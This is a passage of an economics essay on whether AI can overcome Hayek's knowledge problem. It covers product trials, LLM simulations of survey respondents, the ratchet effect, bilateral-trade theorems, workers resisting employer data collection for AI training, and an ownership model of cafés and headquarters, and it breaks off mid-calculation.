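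Boettke (2002), in *Information and Knowledge*, uses an engineering student to explain his contrast between information as a stock and knowledge as a flow. (He admits that the dictionary has these the other way round.) The student knows that the formula she needs is in some textbook in the library. In economists' standard account, she keeps opening books until the expected benefit of one more is no longer worth the effort. But while using the old books on a new problem, she may come up with something that no existing book contains. The standard account leaves this out because it assumes that she knows from the start what kinds of thing she might find.

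The distinction between stock and flow usefully separates looking things up from finding them out, but it doesn't separate machines from people. A language model is a very good way to search the library, but Boettke's example doesn't show that only people can add to it. Programs that prove new theorems have already added a little.

Haggling can produce what Kiesling calls "emergent" knowledge, in the definition that Davidson quotes. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to pay £2 for a dozen eggs and a farmer wants £2.30. She offers to take the small eggs as well, which he usually can't sell, and they agree on £2.10. Before her offer, he had no minimum price for mixed sizes that a survey could have recorded, because the idea hadn't come up. In Knowledge Problem, Kiesling argues that people first perceive and judge, then act, and that data are what remains afterwards. An AI buyer might well have thought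 of mixing the sizes, perhaps sooner, but it would still have had to make the farmer the offer.

### What Sony could have asked

The Cosmos Institute's main example of knowledge that did not exist beforehand is the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Akio Morita, who ran Sony with his co-founder Masaru Ibuka, had noticed that people took large stereos to the beach and listened to music in their cars. According to the Institute, Sony's surveys kept showing no demand for a tape player that could not record, and Morita went ahead against the objections of the rest of the company. (Not quite all of it, since Ibuka had asked for a light player to use on long flights.)

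Sony could have learned quite a lot from surveys asking how many cassettes people owned, how far they carried their stereos and how often they pressed the record button. From the answers, a person or a capable model might have guessed that many people would give up recording for a stereo that fitted in a pocket. The inventor Andreas Pavel had already patented a stereo worn on a belt, and said that manufacturers told him nobody would wear headphones in public. Morita's observations about beaches and cars look very much like pattern recognition, although the Institute claims that he was not recognising a pattern in a richer set of data.

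It could not have checked the guess in the same way. Sony's staff let young people around Tokyo try the machine and learned something they hadn't learned from any questionnaire, because these people were now hearing the music. Even so, a few demonstrations couldn't show whether wearing headphones on a train would still seem odd once thousands of people did it. Sony made 30,000 machines, sold only about 3,000 in the first month, and sold the rest by the end of the second.

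Morita was wrong about part of it too. He thought it would be rude to listen alone, so the first model had two headphone sockets and a button that let the two listeners talk over the music. Although he had the best hunch in the company, he learned only after people bought the player that they mostly listened alone. Sony soon dropped the button.

The Walkman is famous because it succeeded. The British inventor Clive Sinclair acted on a similar conviction in 1985 when he launched the C5, a small electric tricycle. His company made about 14,000 and sold about 5,000 before it went into receivership. An entrepreneur's confidence before a launch is not knowledge, even though the launch then shows whether he was right.

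### Spruce trees and squirrels' ears

The political scientist James Scott made a related argument about governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Foresters in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber the state owned, which is hard to work out in a mixed wood. They replaced much of the mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, that they could easily count and cut. The first generation grew well, but the second often grew much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and other species that kept the soil fertile. Peasants had also used the mixed woods for grazing, firewood and medicines, none of which appeared in the timber accounts.

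Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge that such schemes override. In one of his examples, Native Americans are said to have advised settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were as big as a squirrel's ear. An almanac gives one date for a whole region, but the leaves come out early in a warm spring and late in a cold valley. He also thought big companies simplify the world in much the same way as states, so his argument is not simply a case for markets.

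Most of this knowledge existed before the planners came. The foresters destroyed some of it and ignored the rest. But a soil thermometer can replace the oak leaf, and scientists later worked out much of what had gone wrong with the spruce. Scott shows how a planner does damage by acting on a few measurements more convincingly than he shows that nobody could have taken more. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's essay concluded from Scott that a state with machine vision and language models might never plan everything, but could plan far more than states do now and cause significant damage in the process.

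Some knowledge outside markets comes into being only when people deal with one another. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, describes a programmer who knows that her company's system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. She sees this as an ordinary technical compromise. Someone else in the company knows who the users are and what might happen to them if the data leaked. Neither knows there is a privacy problem until they talk. Gogoll points out that no price brings such facts together as prices do for tin. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can be sure of a technology's effects until many people use it, and by then it is very hard to change. A small trial may therefore miss important effects.

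Preferences raise a further difficulty, because people may not have decided what they want when a planner asks. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods such as toasters, let them choose between two, and asked them to rate the goods again. The second time, they rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this pattern could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed, because choices also reveal existing preferences that the first ratings measured badly. Later experiments that accounted for this still found some change, but part of what looks like newly formed preference was there already.

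Deliberation can change views by much more. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues gathered about 500 American voters for a long weekend to discuss policy with one another and with experts. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to have to go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. A model trained on opinion polls could have predicted the 79%, but to predict the 40% it would also have had to predict what these voters would say to one another. Even a correct prediction would not give a planner the voters' consent.

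### A forecast that people can read

People also react to forecasts about themselves. Suppose the shop now sells hot lunches, and its AI system publishes a daily forecast of the number of customers so that people can avoid the queue. The more customers it predicts, the more people stay away:

customers = 90 − 0.5 × forecast

If the system predicts 90, only 45 people come. If it then predicts 45, about 68 come. But if it predicts 60, exactly 60 come, and the forecast is right even though everyone has read it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that such a forecast exists whenever people's reactions vary smoothly and stay within limits.

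The system can find the right forecast here without the formula. If it predicts each day that the previous day's number of customers will come again, its forecasts go 90, 45, 68, 56, 62 and settle at 60. This method fails if people react three times as strongly, so that customers = 150 − 1.5 × forecast. A forecast of 60 would still come true, but a system that starts at 70 and copies the previous day's figure gets 45, then about 82, then 26, and moves further from 60 each day. And if everybody stays at home whenever the forecast is above 60 and everybody comes otherwise, no single number can be right.

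The Cosmos Institute ends its essay by saying that a plan would destroy the system the planner had to model. Judging by the lunch queue example, this seems to depend on how strongly people react. Mild reactions do little harm, and a planner can allow for them. She can allow for strong reactions only by making announcements and learning how people respond to them.

An economy full of capable AI agents would probably be harder to predict. If the farmer, the wholesaler and the customers all have agents, those agents will read the shop's forecasts, guess its next move and act within seconds. When two equally clever players try to outguess each other, as in the game where one wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, neither can do better than choosing at random. Extra intelligence doesn't help a player predict a random choice. In May 2010, when much simpler programs did a large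 share of the trading, American share prices fell by about 9% and mostly recovered, all within about half an hour.

However, if many of the agents are copies of one model, its owner can run another copy and see what it does. A planner who supplied everyone's agents might find them more predictable than the people they replaced, at least until users gave them private instructions.

### Bing's headlines and simulated customers

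Writers draw three conclusions from the examples of the lunch and the Walkman. One is that nobody can know the result of a trial before it happens. Another is that the trial has to happen in the real world. The boldest is that people have to run it themselves.

There is good evidence that people are bad at predicting the result. In *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017), Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke described a case from Microsoft's search engine Bing. An employee suggested a small change to how ads displayed their headlines. Managers gave it low priority, and it waited more than six months until an engineer tested it on some of the site's visitors. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Google and Bing had enormous records of what their users did, yet Kohavi and Thomke reported that only 10 to 20% of the experiments there had positive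 results.

But a firm may not need to know. Suppose that selling hot lunches on a street would gain £5,000 if people want them and lose £5,000 if they don't, and that a £500 trial would show which is true. If a model predicts a 60% chance that people want them, launching without a trial is worth £1,000 on average, while running the trial first is worth £2,500. At 95%, launching without a trial is worth £4,500 and running the trial first £4,250. With these figures, the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 10%. Better forecasts therefore reduce the number of trials worth running, though they don't remove the uncertainty.

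So it matters how well a machine can simulate customers. The results so far depend a good deal on what researchers ask it to predict. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as each person. It matched about 69% of their answers. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model did 85% as well as they did. Given little more than a person's age, sex, race and politics, it still did about 71% as well as they did. Much of its accuracy therefore came from how such people usually answer.

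Models have also predicted averages well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects (1 would be perfect), and the correlation was no worse for experiments not yet published. To predict choices, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of those experiments, it predicted new participants' decisions better than psychologists' specialised models.

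Simulating a particular person in a new situation has gone much worse. In 2025 Peng, Gui and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their answers to detailed earlier questionnaires, then compared each twin with the real person on 164 measures in 19 new studies. The average correlation was about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. The twins also varied less than the people did, which is a serious problem for anyone using them to look for unusual customers. Newer models may do better.

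Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing product research when they compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 real answers about 57 personal care products. The simulated answers were about 90% as reliable as those of people answering twice, which could save a toothpaste company a lot of money. But the simulation was reproducing a survey, and Sony's survey was wrong, so even a perfect simulation of it would have given Morita a reason not to go ahead.

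A simulation can replace a real trial when the choice resembles earlier ones and people make it more or less independently. It is much less likely to do so when the product is unfamiliar, or when what people want depends on what others start doing. Simulation is therefore more likely to work for a retail chain deciding where to sell hot lunches, which people on thousands of other streets have already bought, than for someone inventing the Walkman.

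### Who has to run the trial?

Even if the lunch trial must take place on the real street, the shopkeeper doesn't have to run it. An AI system can order the soup, put up a sign, charge £6 on Monday and £5 on Tuesday, and count the bowls sold. Websites have for years used programs that do something similar, sending more visitors to whichever version of a page is doing better. The agent Luna, which already runs a shop for Andon Labs, does this with real stock. The customers have to be people, because the trial tests what people will buy, but it doesn't follow that a person has to run it.

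The knowledge-as-process view could therefore be right that useful knowledge comes from acting and dealing with others, but wrong that this prevents a machine from acquiring it. The machine would have helped produce the knowledge rather than gathered a finished stock of it.

Kirzner's work suggests a better reason for keeping many separate people involved. As Boettke explains it, entrepreneurs cannot all be alert to the same opportunities, because nobody will profit from an opportunity that everyone can see. Ten thousand shops run by copies of one model may notice and miss the same things. Their owner could tell the copies to vary what they try, but random variation is a poor substitute for somebody like Morita, who persisted with one unpopular idea. By contrast, the research agents that Kirgis and Kapoor's team studied soon dropped their boldest ideas. That may change with better models,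 but for now it is a reason to want experimenters who differ from one another as much as people do.

### Caring, owning and choosing goals

Austrian-school economists have several replies to the suggestion that AI could do the discovering. In one, quoted in Knowledge Problem, Stephen Phelan argues that a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because it doesn't care how its decisions turn out. In his view, it tries to win at chess or avoid hitting a pedestrian only because people tell it to.

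This may be true, but people also tell hired shop managers to care about profit, and chains still open new shops. A stake limits how long someone can go on being wrong. The Cosmos Institute notes that an entrepreneur who bets badly loses his own capital, whereas a society that abolished its price system would be making a single bet it could not take back. That is a strong argument for many separate budgets that can each run out. An AI system can choose the soup while a human owner supplies the budget and bears the loss.

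The reply about ownership is harder to answer. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that advances in computing cannot replace the competitive discovery that takes place within a market. In the lunch trial, the system must know what the soup, gas and counter space cost to find out whether a £6 lunch makes money, and those prices are informative because the owners could have sold to someone else. If one system owned the farms, the gas and every shop, it would be on both sides of each of these sales and would have to make up the prices itself. It could still learn how many lunches people buy at £6, but it would have trouble learning whether the soup would have been better used elsewhere, which is Mises's calculation problem. The owners' agents would not have to be human, though.

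Davidson reports that Phelan and Nikolai Wenzel, in joint work, concluded that big data, AI and quantum computing do not solve the discovery problem, and agrees with them. Their point counts against Lange's computer, which was to work out the answer from figures it was given. It is a weaker objection to a system that gets new figures by trading. The economists Dapprich and Greenwood, however, reject the claim that faster computers make no difference, arguing in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that technological advances affect whether socialist planning is feasible.

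Davidson's argument rests on Kiesling's claim that no "ex-ante, non-market mechanism", meaning a method that works out the answer in advance and without trading, can replicate contextual knowledge. Davidson asserts that AI is such a mechanism. That description fits a model that studies old sales records and issues a plan, but not one that buys eggs, negotiates their price and then finds out whether they sell. He says elsewhere that how AI gets real-world experience is an open question, which seems more accurate than his conclusion.

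Martinelli relies on a different sort of judgement, the ability to choose new goals. He distinguishes a speed camera, which reacts to a fixed trigger, from a chess program, which can choose how to reach a goal that somebody set. Only people, he argues, can set themselves a new goal, as when an office worker suddenly gets up and goes for a walk by the lake. Entrepreneurs do this when they try something new, so removing them removes the source of innovation.

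His argument depends on no AI system ever being able to do the same. In a footnote, he says it is reasonable to assume that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle, because people cannot model the complexity of the human mind. But this is roughly what the compute-centric side disputes, so the argument will persuade only people who already agree. It is also unclear that an entrepreneur's new goals are so different from a chess program's new plans. Morita, for example, wanted Sony to sell products, and the Walkman was a surprising way to do that.

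A less ambitious part of Martinelli's argument does not depend on what machines can become. He points out that a central plan cannot tolerate entrepreneurs who depart from it to pursue their own profit, and that would apply to AI entrepreneurs as well. Suppose a planner had a million agents capable of discovering things, and one of them wanted to bid for the oven that the plan had given to the bakery. If the planner refused, she would never find out whether the agent was right. Letting all the agents bid, with budgets they could lose, would create something very like a market.

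## Will people hand over what they know?

The farmer who supplies the corner shop knows the lowest price he would take for a tray of eggs. This isn't tacit knowledge, because he could state it as a single number, and he knows it before anyone makes him an offer. He keeps it to himself to get a better price. A central planner will face this behaviour wherever people expect to lose by being honest, as Soviet planners did for decades.

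A Soviet factory manager earned a bonus for meeting his target, but good results this year usually brought a higher target next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because the target goes up easily and hardly ever comes down. The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers after the Second World War and found that they routinely kept some capacity in reserve and didn't report it.

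Suppose a steelworks can make 100 units a year, or 95 when its old furnace breaks down, which happens in half of all years. The ministry believes it can make only 80 and sets that as the first target. The manager gets 1,000 roubles for meeting the target and 50 more for each unit above it. If he beats the target, the ministry raises it to what he made and never lowers it, even after a breakdown. If he makes 100 units in the first year, he earns 2,000 roubles. But after that he will miss his target whenever the furnace breaks down, so he can expect only about 500 roubles a year, for a total of about 6,500 over ten years. If he instead makes 81 units, then 82, and so on up to 90, he earns 1,050 roubles every year, or 10,500 over ten years, and the country gets about 120 fewer units of steel.

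Even if the ministry recalculated its plan every minute, it would not notice that the manager was holding back, because the steelworks always delivers slightly more than the plan requires. The ministry would do better to promise to keep the target at 80 for ten years. The manager would then make as much as he could and earn at least 1,750 roubles a year. But he knows that once he has shown he can make 100 units, a ministry short of steel will want to break its promise.

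### Paying people to be honest

Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead people to act on what they privately know, often by making honesty pay. Soviet planners tried a rule of this kind in the early 1970s, which the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976). In a simplified version, the manager promises an output himself. For each unit by which his promise exceeds the ministry's figure of 80, he gets 50 roubles. He gets 30 for each unit he makes beyond his promise and loses 70 for each unit he falls short. If he knows that he can make 100 units, his bonus depends on his promise as follows:

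| Promise | Reward for the promise | Adjustment for actual output | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 500 | +300 | 800 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 1,500 | −700 | 800 |

He does best by telling the truth, and the ministry needn't know anything about his furnace. But the rule works only for one year. If a promise of 100 becomes the ministry's starting point for the next year, he again has a reason to promise less.

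Fernández Salguero's simulation of a contest between a planner and two markets also tested honesty, and participants who exaggerated ended up worse off. He points out that the test did not use a genuine Groves mechanism, a payment rule that makes each person bear the effect of his report on everyone else. The penalties deterred the one kind of exaggeration in the program, but they might not deter people who lie in some other way or agree on a story beforehand.

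### Why some good trades never happen

Even the best rule has a limit, which appears in the simplest possible trade. The farmer has one tray of eggs, and the shopkeeper might buy it. Each knows what the eggs are worth to them but not to the other, the two values are unrelated, and either could be higher. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that if both people are free to refuse and nobody puts in outside money, no way of bargaining can ensure that the sale happens exactly when the eggs are worth more to the shopkeeper than to the farmer.

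The proof covers every possible way of bargaining because of a result called the revelation principle. In any bargaining game where both people play as well as they can, a broker could instead ask each of them privately for their true value, work out how they would have played, and carry out the result. Neither would gain by lying, because the broker already uses the strategy that is best for each person given their true value. So if no scheme based on honest reports can produce every good trade, no game can either. This limit applies even to an AI broker with unlimited computing power.

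In the standard example, the value each person puts on the eggs is equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £1. The eggs are worth more to the shopkeeper half the time, and in those cases the difference averages a third of a pound. If every good trade happened, the average gain would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of a pound, or about 17p.

Now suppose that each writes down a price. If hers is at least as high as his, they trade halfway between the two. Every good trade would happen if both wrote down their true values, but then either could do better by shading the number a little. Economists have found a pair of strategies from which neither has any reason to depart:

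- farmer's price = 2/3 × his value + 1/4
- shopkeeper's price = 2/3 × her value + 1/12

If the eggs are worth 50p to him and 70p to her, he asks for about 58p and she offers 55p, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 20p between them. With these strategies they trade only when her value exceeds his by at least 25p. That happens in 9 cases out of 32, with an average gain of 50p, so the average gain over all cases is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64 of a pound, or about 14p. This is about 84% of the most they could gain on average.

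Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary scheme that pays for itself does better in this example. An outsider could make every good trade happen with a subsidy, but it would have to average at least 1/6 of a pound per pair, which equals the average gain per pair from all those trades. More computing power does not recover the missing 16% as long as the two values stay private.

Markets lose this money as well as planners, so the theorem is not an argument for one over the other. A planner who can give orders may even do better. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier schemes that achieve every good trade without a subsidy, but leave some people expecting to do worse than if they had refused to take part. A planner could simply forbid refusal. (The farmer would then have a reason to hide the hens, which the theorem assumes everyone can see.)

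The loss also shrinks when there are many buyers and sellers, and trade can then come close to full efficiency (Schottmüller, 2023, *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*). The theorem therefore matters most for one-off deals between two people, where much local knowledge is found. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) drops an assumption about how people value money and shows that fully efficient trade is then often possible even between two people.

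Schottmüller also calculated that in the eggs example, the farmer and the shopkeeper could achieve about 97.5% of the possible gain if they had only a rough idea of their own values. They would make some bad trades, but they would have less private knowledge to exploit. An AI adviser could in principle keep both of them unsure of their values, but few people would hire an adviser to do that. He adds that the problem disappears if the two values are closely enough related, because a broker can then use what one person reports to check what the other reports. That should encourage supporters of the compute-centric view, since a system with enough data might find such relationships everywhere.

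### Working out the farmer's price without asking

Supporters of the compute-centric view can reply that people don't need to report what they know, because AI can learn from records of what they do, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue. A system could estimate the farmer's lowest price from the cost of feed, the size of his flock and the prices he has accepted from other shops.

It would only need to know the farmer's lowest price. If that was 50p, it could fix the price there and let the shopkeeper decide whether to buy. She would buy whenever the eggs were worth more than that to her, which would recover the whole 1/6 of a pound. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the farmer's value would no longer be private.

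But at that price the farmer never makes a profit on the eggs. If he realises that the system bases its price on the lowest he has ever accepted, he will start refusing low offers from everyone, even when he has eggs going to waste. He is then in the same position as the manager of the steelworks. The system could leave him some profit to keep him cooperative, but it would have to judge how much from the offers he refuses. Because he knows this, he would still have a reason to refuse low offers.

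A field experiment in Kenya offers some evidence that people do this. The economists Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight paid people according to how they used their phones, and people changed their habits to suit the payment rule. The researchers also built a rule that allowed for how hard each habit was to change, and it worked better than an ordinary one. So inference can still work despite some manipulation when faking is hard. The farmer can easily refuse a low offer, but he would find it harder to hide how much feed his hens eat. He might also have his own AI agent that is good at hiding things.

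Privacy law limits what a system may observe. In 2026 Meta began recording how its staff used their computers, but only in the United States. Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026) reports that Italy bans electronic monitoring of workers' productivity, and that German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor, thought that Meta's programme would probably break European data protection law. Such laws can stop a company from collecting this data for a long time, but they protect less against a government that wants to plan the economy, since it may be able to change them.

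Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, argue that a central planner would need cameras on every corner, microphones on everybody, spies in the cafés and perhaps probes in people's brains. They expect people to resist this, as people have resisted earlier planners who tried to make them easier to observe. Cost looks like a weaker barrier, at least for the microphones. At telephone quality, everything one person says and hears in a year at work takes up about 15 gigabytes, which costs a few pounds a year to store.

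Many employers have already bought tools to monitor their workers. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of American firms said they monitored their workers in some way. More than half monitored what workers wrote or said to one another. Among the firms that collected data this way, 90% gave workers no way to opt out.

### Why teach your replacement?

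Meta announced its recording programme to staff in April 2026. The software logged keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements in a list of work applications and took occasional screenshots. International Business Times' *Meta Installs Software to Track US Employees' Mouse Movements and Keystrokes* quotes a spokesman who said models needed real examples of people using computers. The day before, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had told staff he wanted AI agents to do most of the work while people directed and reviewed them. Meta was also planning to cut a tenth of its workforce, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*.

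At first, employees could not opt out of Meta's programme to turn their activity into AI data. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 of them signed a petition to end it. Some worried that the software would capture passwords and immigration papers, and others worried that they were helping to build their own replacements. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month, an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations, and Meta switched the software off within hours. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta said it would be optional if it returned.

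The petition had not stopped the recording, so the leak probably mattered more than the protest. It is also unclear how much Meta lost. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that a manager said in July that the company had not used the data to train its latest models, while Bosworth said the data had proved more useful than expected. Meta said it wanted to teach its models skills like choosing from drop-down menus. Nobody needs to keep such skills secret, but software that records them also records whatever else is on the screen.

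In China, some workers have resisted less openly. Managers at technology companies have been telling staff to document how they work so that AI agents can reproduce it, according to The Insider's *Китайских работников IT-сферы массово заставляют тренировать собственных ИИ-заменителей*, a Russian account of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A tool called Colleague Skill uses a worker's messages and files to write a manual for an agent to imitate him, including his punctuation. An engineer in Shanghai who tried it found the result surprisingly accurate. Its creator said he made it as a provocation.

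Koki Xu, an AI product manager in Beijing, responded with a tool that rewrites such instructions to make them useless to an agent. It has light, medium and heavy settings, depending on how closely the boss is watching. Financial Express' *Chinese employees using AI to get their colleagues fired* says that the rewritten documents still look clear and professional but leave out critical details. A video about the tool got more than 5 million likes, though this doesn't show how many people have used it. Financial Express also repeats a story from social media about workers who quietly build agents to do their colleagues' jobs, hoping the company will dismiss the colleagues instead of them. If this is common, withholding knowledge may not protect workers' jobs.

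Cullen and colleagues tested whether people share less once they know what their data is for. They showed about a thousand employed Americans a video on what AI can do at work. For half of them, the video also explained that firms can train such systems on records of employees' work. That group said they would be more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to leave their work undocumented. Among people with useful information in their private messages or AI prompt history, those who saw the longer video were about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer.

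People do not always do what they say they will in a survey, so a later version of the study offered money. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41% of those who had learned about the training from a short video refused a $10 bonus for their past survey answers, compared with 25% of the others. All the participants earned money by answering surveys, so an AI system trained on their answers could compete with them. The difference is large for a short video, but most people in both groups still took the $10.

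Cullen and colleagues explain the refusals with a model in which a worker's openness today weakens her position when she next negotiates her pay. The model is very close to the Soviet case. They suggest that withholding could do so much damage that the firm itself would be better off promising never to train AI on its workers' data. The firm can't write full disclosure into a contract because it doesn't know what its workers know.

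This may also affect how to read earlier successes. The customer-support tool that raised output by 15% had learned from the chats of a company's best agents, who probably had not expected their chats to be used that way. Agents who knew might have held something back, but they could not have held back much without serving their customers badly and losing pay or even their jobs. The shopkeeper can easily leave her agreement with the farmer out of the records, but it is much harder for her to withhold anything she has to do in front of the camera all day.

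### Selling it one at a time

A firm could pay people for what they know instead of recording them in secret. About 70% of the workers Cullen and colleagues asked wanted the right to sell their own work data. Such a right would remove the reason for hiding the data, but it might not make the workers richer.

Suppose two fitters know the same tricks, and a system trained on recordings of either one would earn their firm £20,000. Once the firm has one fitter's recordings, the other's are worth nothing to it, so it can make the two compete until the price is close to zero. If one sells and the other refuses, the one who refuses still loses, because the firm can now manage without him and has less reason to pay him well. If the two could sell only together, the firm would get nothing without their agreement and might have to give them half of the £20,000. Cullen and colleagues therefore favour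 collective ownership, though they admit their model leaves out disagreements within a union.

The union would also have to include everyone else who knows the tricks. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models. They had no banking jobs to protect, and current bankers could hardly stop them. But former bankers can teach an AI only general methods, such as how to value a company for a takeover, because they don't know what a particular client is worried about this week.

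Drago and Laine make a wider argument about bargaining power. They fear an "intelligence curse", in which powerful people who no longer need anyone's labour lose their reason to care what happens to ordinary people, much as some oil-rich governments neglect their citizens. They argue that people's continuing relevance rests on their tacit knowledge. They want each person to control AI tools trained on that person's own knowledge, instead of companies automating people from above. Drago has a commercial interest in this because he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company whose approach to privacy he discusses in Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

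They use "tacit" for anything that an individual can see and society as a whole cannot. One of their examples is knowing that your neighbours want a coffee shop because they keep saying so, which you could report in a sentence. Whether other people have the same knowledge is a more useful question than whether it is tacit. Nearly everyone can ride a bicycle, so the skill gives nobody bargaining power. The shopkeeper has bargaining power because few other people know her customers, whether or not she could write down what she knows.

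Their remedy also carries a risk. Until the shopkeeper trains a personal model, a company that wants her judgement has to hire her or watch her for years. Afterwards, her judgement exists as a file. Even if she owns and guards the file, an employer could make access to it a condition of the job, and someone who badly needs the job will probably agree. Her control would then depend on the law and on how many other people were selling similar files.

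### Who will bother to learn?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentive to invest in their own skills. Suppose an assistant gives up £6,000 in pay elsewhere to spend a year getting to know the street, and can then earn an extra £2,000 a year. She gains overall if her advantage lasts more than three years. If the chain can copy what she knows after one year, she loses £4,000 and would be better off taking the other job.

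Others might never get the chance to acquire tacit knowledge. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) studies what happens when AI lets senior workers do without juniors, who would have learned on the job. In his model, competing firms automate more early-career work than is good for society, and the next generation is worse off. This result is theoretical, and it leaves open how much AI can teach. Some of the customer-support agents kept performing better when their AI tool broke down, which suggests they had learned from it, but they still had jobs in which to learn.

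How much the chain loses depends on whether its system still needs to learn from people. If the system can find out what customers on the street want by running its own trials, the chain loses little when the assistant takes the other job, though she may earn less than she would have before. If it can't, the chain will need someone who knows the street each time it changes. The chain could pay assistants to keep learning, but it would have to promise not to use what they learned to replace them. They would have as much reason to doubt that promise as the manager of the steelworks had.

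## If local knowledge can be copied, who will make the decisions?

Suppose a café manager has spent three years learning what people on her street like to eat, and an AI system can now copy all of it for the chain she works with. Somebody still has to choose the menu, order the bread and decide whether to buy a second oven. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as a question about ownership. No contract can cover everything that might come up, and whoever owns the café decides whatever the contract leaves out. (The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed this way of thinking about firms between 1986 and 1990.)

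### Two cafés and a headquarters

The model has two café managers and a headquarters. The three first agree on who will own each café. Each then makes an effort that no contract could specify. A manager might learn to cook a dish that is popular in her neighbourhood, and headquarters might improve the ordering system. Finally, the three share what the cafés earn. Each bears the full cost of their own effort but gets only part of what it earns, so they all do too little. The best ownership arrangement is the one that gets them to do more.

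The shares depend on what headquarters and the two managers could each earn without the others. The model calculates them with the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. The managers can work with headquarters but not directly with each other. When a manager joins, she therefore has nobody to work with in half of the orders, only headquarters in a sixth, and both headquarters and, through it, the other manager in a third.

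Suppose a little extra effort by one manager would add £60 a week if she worked with headquarters and it had only her café. Working alone, she could earn a share α of that. If headquarters ran both cafés together, sending spare staff or bread from one to the other, the £60 would grow by a factor of λ, the gain from coordination. With α = 0.2 and λ = 1.5, the same effort adds £12 a week if she works alone and £90 if she works with headquarters and it runs both cafés.

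If she owns her café, the effort earns her half of £12 and a sixth of £60, which comes to £16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to run by herself, but she gets a sixth of the larger sum, or £10 × λ. (She also gets a third of what the effort adds when all three work together, which is the same in both cases.) So central ownership rewards her more if λ is above 1.6. For any α, the condition is

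λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient. Central ownership may also be more efficient at a lower λ if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

So far, everyone in the model has the same knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add local knowledge as a second asset, and assume that a café is worthless to anyone without the knowledge that goes with it. If the manager can't pass on her knowledge, headquarters will earn nothing from the ovens without her, even if it owns them. When she and headquarters work as a pair, the second café adds nothing because its own manager is absent. Her reward under central ownership is therefore only £10, however large λ is, while she would get £16 as an owner. Headquarters' reward is the same either way, so she should own the café.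 This is their version of Hayek's case for the man on the spot.

If AI can copy what she knows, headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, and the test λ > 1 + 3α applies again. With λ = 2, central ownership would now raise her reward from £16 to £20. The model assumes, without proof, that AI can copy managers' knowledge.

A chain that passes this test gives its managers more reason to learn, because their effort is worth more when the cafés are run together. This seems to conflict with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's warning that centralisation could discourage people from investing in their own skills. The warning makes more sense if the chain no longer needs managers, but the model always has two.

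The model also leaves out much of what worried Hayek. Whoever owns the cafés, the three always end up working together and using everything they know. Ownership affects how hard they try, but nobody orders the wrong bread out of ignorance or loses a good deal by hiding what they know, as the farmer and the shopkeeper did over the eggs. The model also has no market to produce the new signals that Acemoglu found in Hayek's essay.

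### How many cafés can headquarters follow?

Even if headquarters owned all the knowledge, it might not have time to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second. They therefore extend the model to N cafés, of which headquarters can process only K. The condition becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

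With two cafés and room to process both, this is the same as before. With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, the gain from coordination has to be very large until headquarters can process most of them:

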